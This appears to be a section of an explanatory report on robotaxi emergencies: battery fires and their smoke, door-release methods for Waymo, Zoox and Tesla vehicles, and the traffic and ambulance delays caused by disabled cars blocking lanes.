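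Firefighters can treat a small fire that has not reached the high-voltage system like any other car fire. Zoox warns that putting out a burning battery in its robotaxi may take up to 40,000 gallons of water, 80 times what a fire engine with a 500-gallon tank carries, and that foam will not put it out. A battery fire in a Waymo can take up to 24 hours to extinguish, so Waymo advises crews to consider letting it burn while they protect the surroundings. Letting it burn is much easier on an open road than in a narrow street full of people.

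A damaged battery can reignite after the flames are out, so Tesla tells crews to store a burned car outside, at least 15 metres from other vehicles and buildings.

Waymo and Zoox list nearly the same hazards in smoke from their burning vehicles: oxides of carbon, sulphuric acid, nickel, lithium, copper and cobalt. These lists are manufacturers' warnings rather than measurements from burning robotaxis. Burning lithium-ion cells can also give off hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas that neither list includes. Zoox advises firefighters to stay upwind. They also need breathing apparatus, which onlookers near a burning car don't have.

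### How riders get out

Locked doors protect riders until the car catches fire. Riders then need to get out at once, possibly without electricity or help from support staff. Waymo tells rescuers to call and ask for the doors to be unlocked only if there is time and no sign of smoke, fire or a heating battery. If rescuers need to get in immediately, Waymo tells them to break a window.

Riders in a Waymo can open the doors by pulling the handle twice, according to a company statement to McClatchy News published in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Waymo's newer Ojai has a door button for boarding, but the company's passenger safety plan does not describe a manual way out. Cars with push-button doors also have mechanical releases, according to Safe Ride News' *Mechanical Alternatives to Electronic Door Buttons* (2026), which recommends learning about them before an emergency.

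Tesla has two robotaxis, the Model Y and the two-seat Cybercab. The Cybercab launched in Austin in September 2026, according to EVwire. The table below combines guides from Zoox and Tesla, including Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet*.

| Robotaxi | Opening from inside with power | Opening from inside without power |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model Y, front | Press the door button | Lift a mechanical handle in the door panel |
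| Tesla Model Y, rear | Press the door button | Remove a cover at the bottom of the door pocket and pull a cable |
| Tesla Cybercab | Use the touchscreen or the inside lever | The door still opens but may be heavy |
| Zoox | Use the touchscreen | Pull up the emergency handle, hold it and pull the right-hand door open |

The Model Y's rear doors are the most worrying because a rider who has never seen the release would have to find a small cover at the bottom of the door, possibly in the dark or in smoke. A visible handle with a glowing label would be much safer. Zoox puts an emergency handle beside each row of seats and marks it with a flashing red light after a collision, though a fire may start without a collision. Zoox's powered doors keep working for only about five minutes after a crash.

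Getting out also ends any chance of driving away. A Waymo will not drive itself with a door open. Tesla's Model Y parks if a passenger's seat belt comes undone, so a rider who unbuckled to move away from a breaking window could interrupt an escape. Tesla could reduce this risk by letting the car continue at low speed until it was clear of the attacker.

Riders should generally stay inside while the windows hold and there is no fire. If there is smoke or flame in the car, they should leave, even though they may then face the attacker, because a burning cabin quickly becomes the greater danger.

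### Blocked lanes and ambulances

A disabled robotaxi also harms people uninvolved in the attack. Even an open door can strand a robotaxi. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, some riders gave up on cars waiting at junctions and left the doors partly open, according to InsideEVs. Min (2026) reports in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* that Waymo now pays gig workers to close doors.

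The total delay to other cars grows with the square of the time a lane is blocked. If λ cars arrive each minute and none can pass, closing the lane for T minutes causes about ½λT² car-minutes of delay. With ten cars a minute and a 15-minute wait for field staff, that is 1,125 car-minutes, or nearly 19 hours. If the damaged car could drive 15 metres to the kerb at 2 mph, it would clear the lane in about 17 seconds and cause less than one car-minute of delay.

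An ambulance is less likely to be in the queue, but delaying one could do far more harm. If an ambulance used the street every six hours on average, the chance of one arriving during a 15-minute blockage would be about 4%, compared with less than 0.1% for a 17-second blockage. The driver might find another way round, but a patient whose heart has stopped may not survive a few minutes' delay.

Whether a car should move to the kerb depends on the damage:

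- A car that has lost only its network connection can pull over by itself.
- A car with a cut tyre can probably creep there.
- A car with covered sensors should move only if it can still see the kerb and everyone near it. A remote operator may have the same blind spot.
- A burning car should stay where it is while the riders get out, since the kerb could bring the flames closer to buildings and parked cars.

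Moving to the kerb can be unsafe even when a damaged car is able to do it. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman while trying to pull over. A damaged car should therefore wait to move until the attacker has left and it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath.

If the car can't move itself, people at the scene may be able to move it. Tesla's staff can give a uniformed officer or firefighter control of a Model Y, or release its wheels so people can push it. The Zoox has no steering wheel and weighs 2,650 kg, and Zoox's ground staff cannot release its parking brake, so it may have to wait for a tow truck.

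Waymo lets staff reposition cars remotely in limited cases, such as on freeways. It could also extend this to city streets, so that staff could move a car with a cut tyre out of traffic once the people around it had gone.
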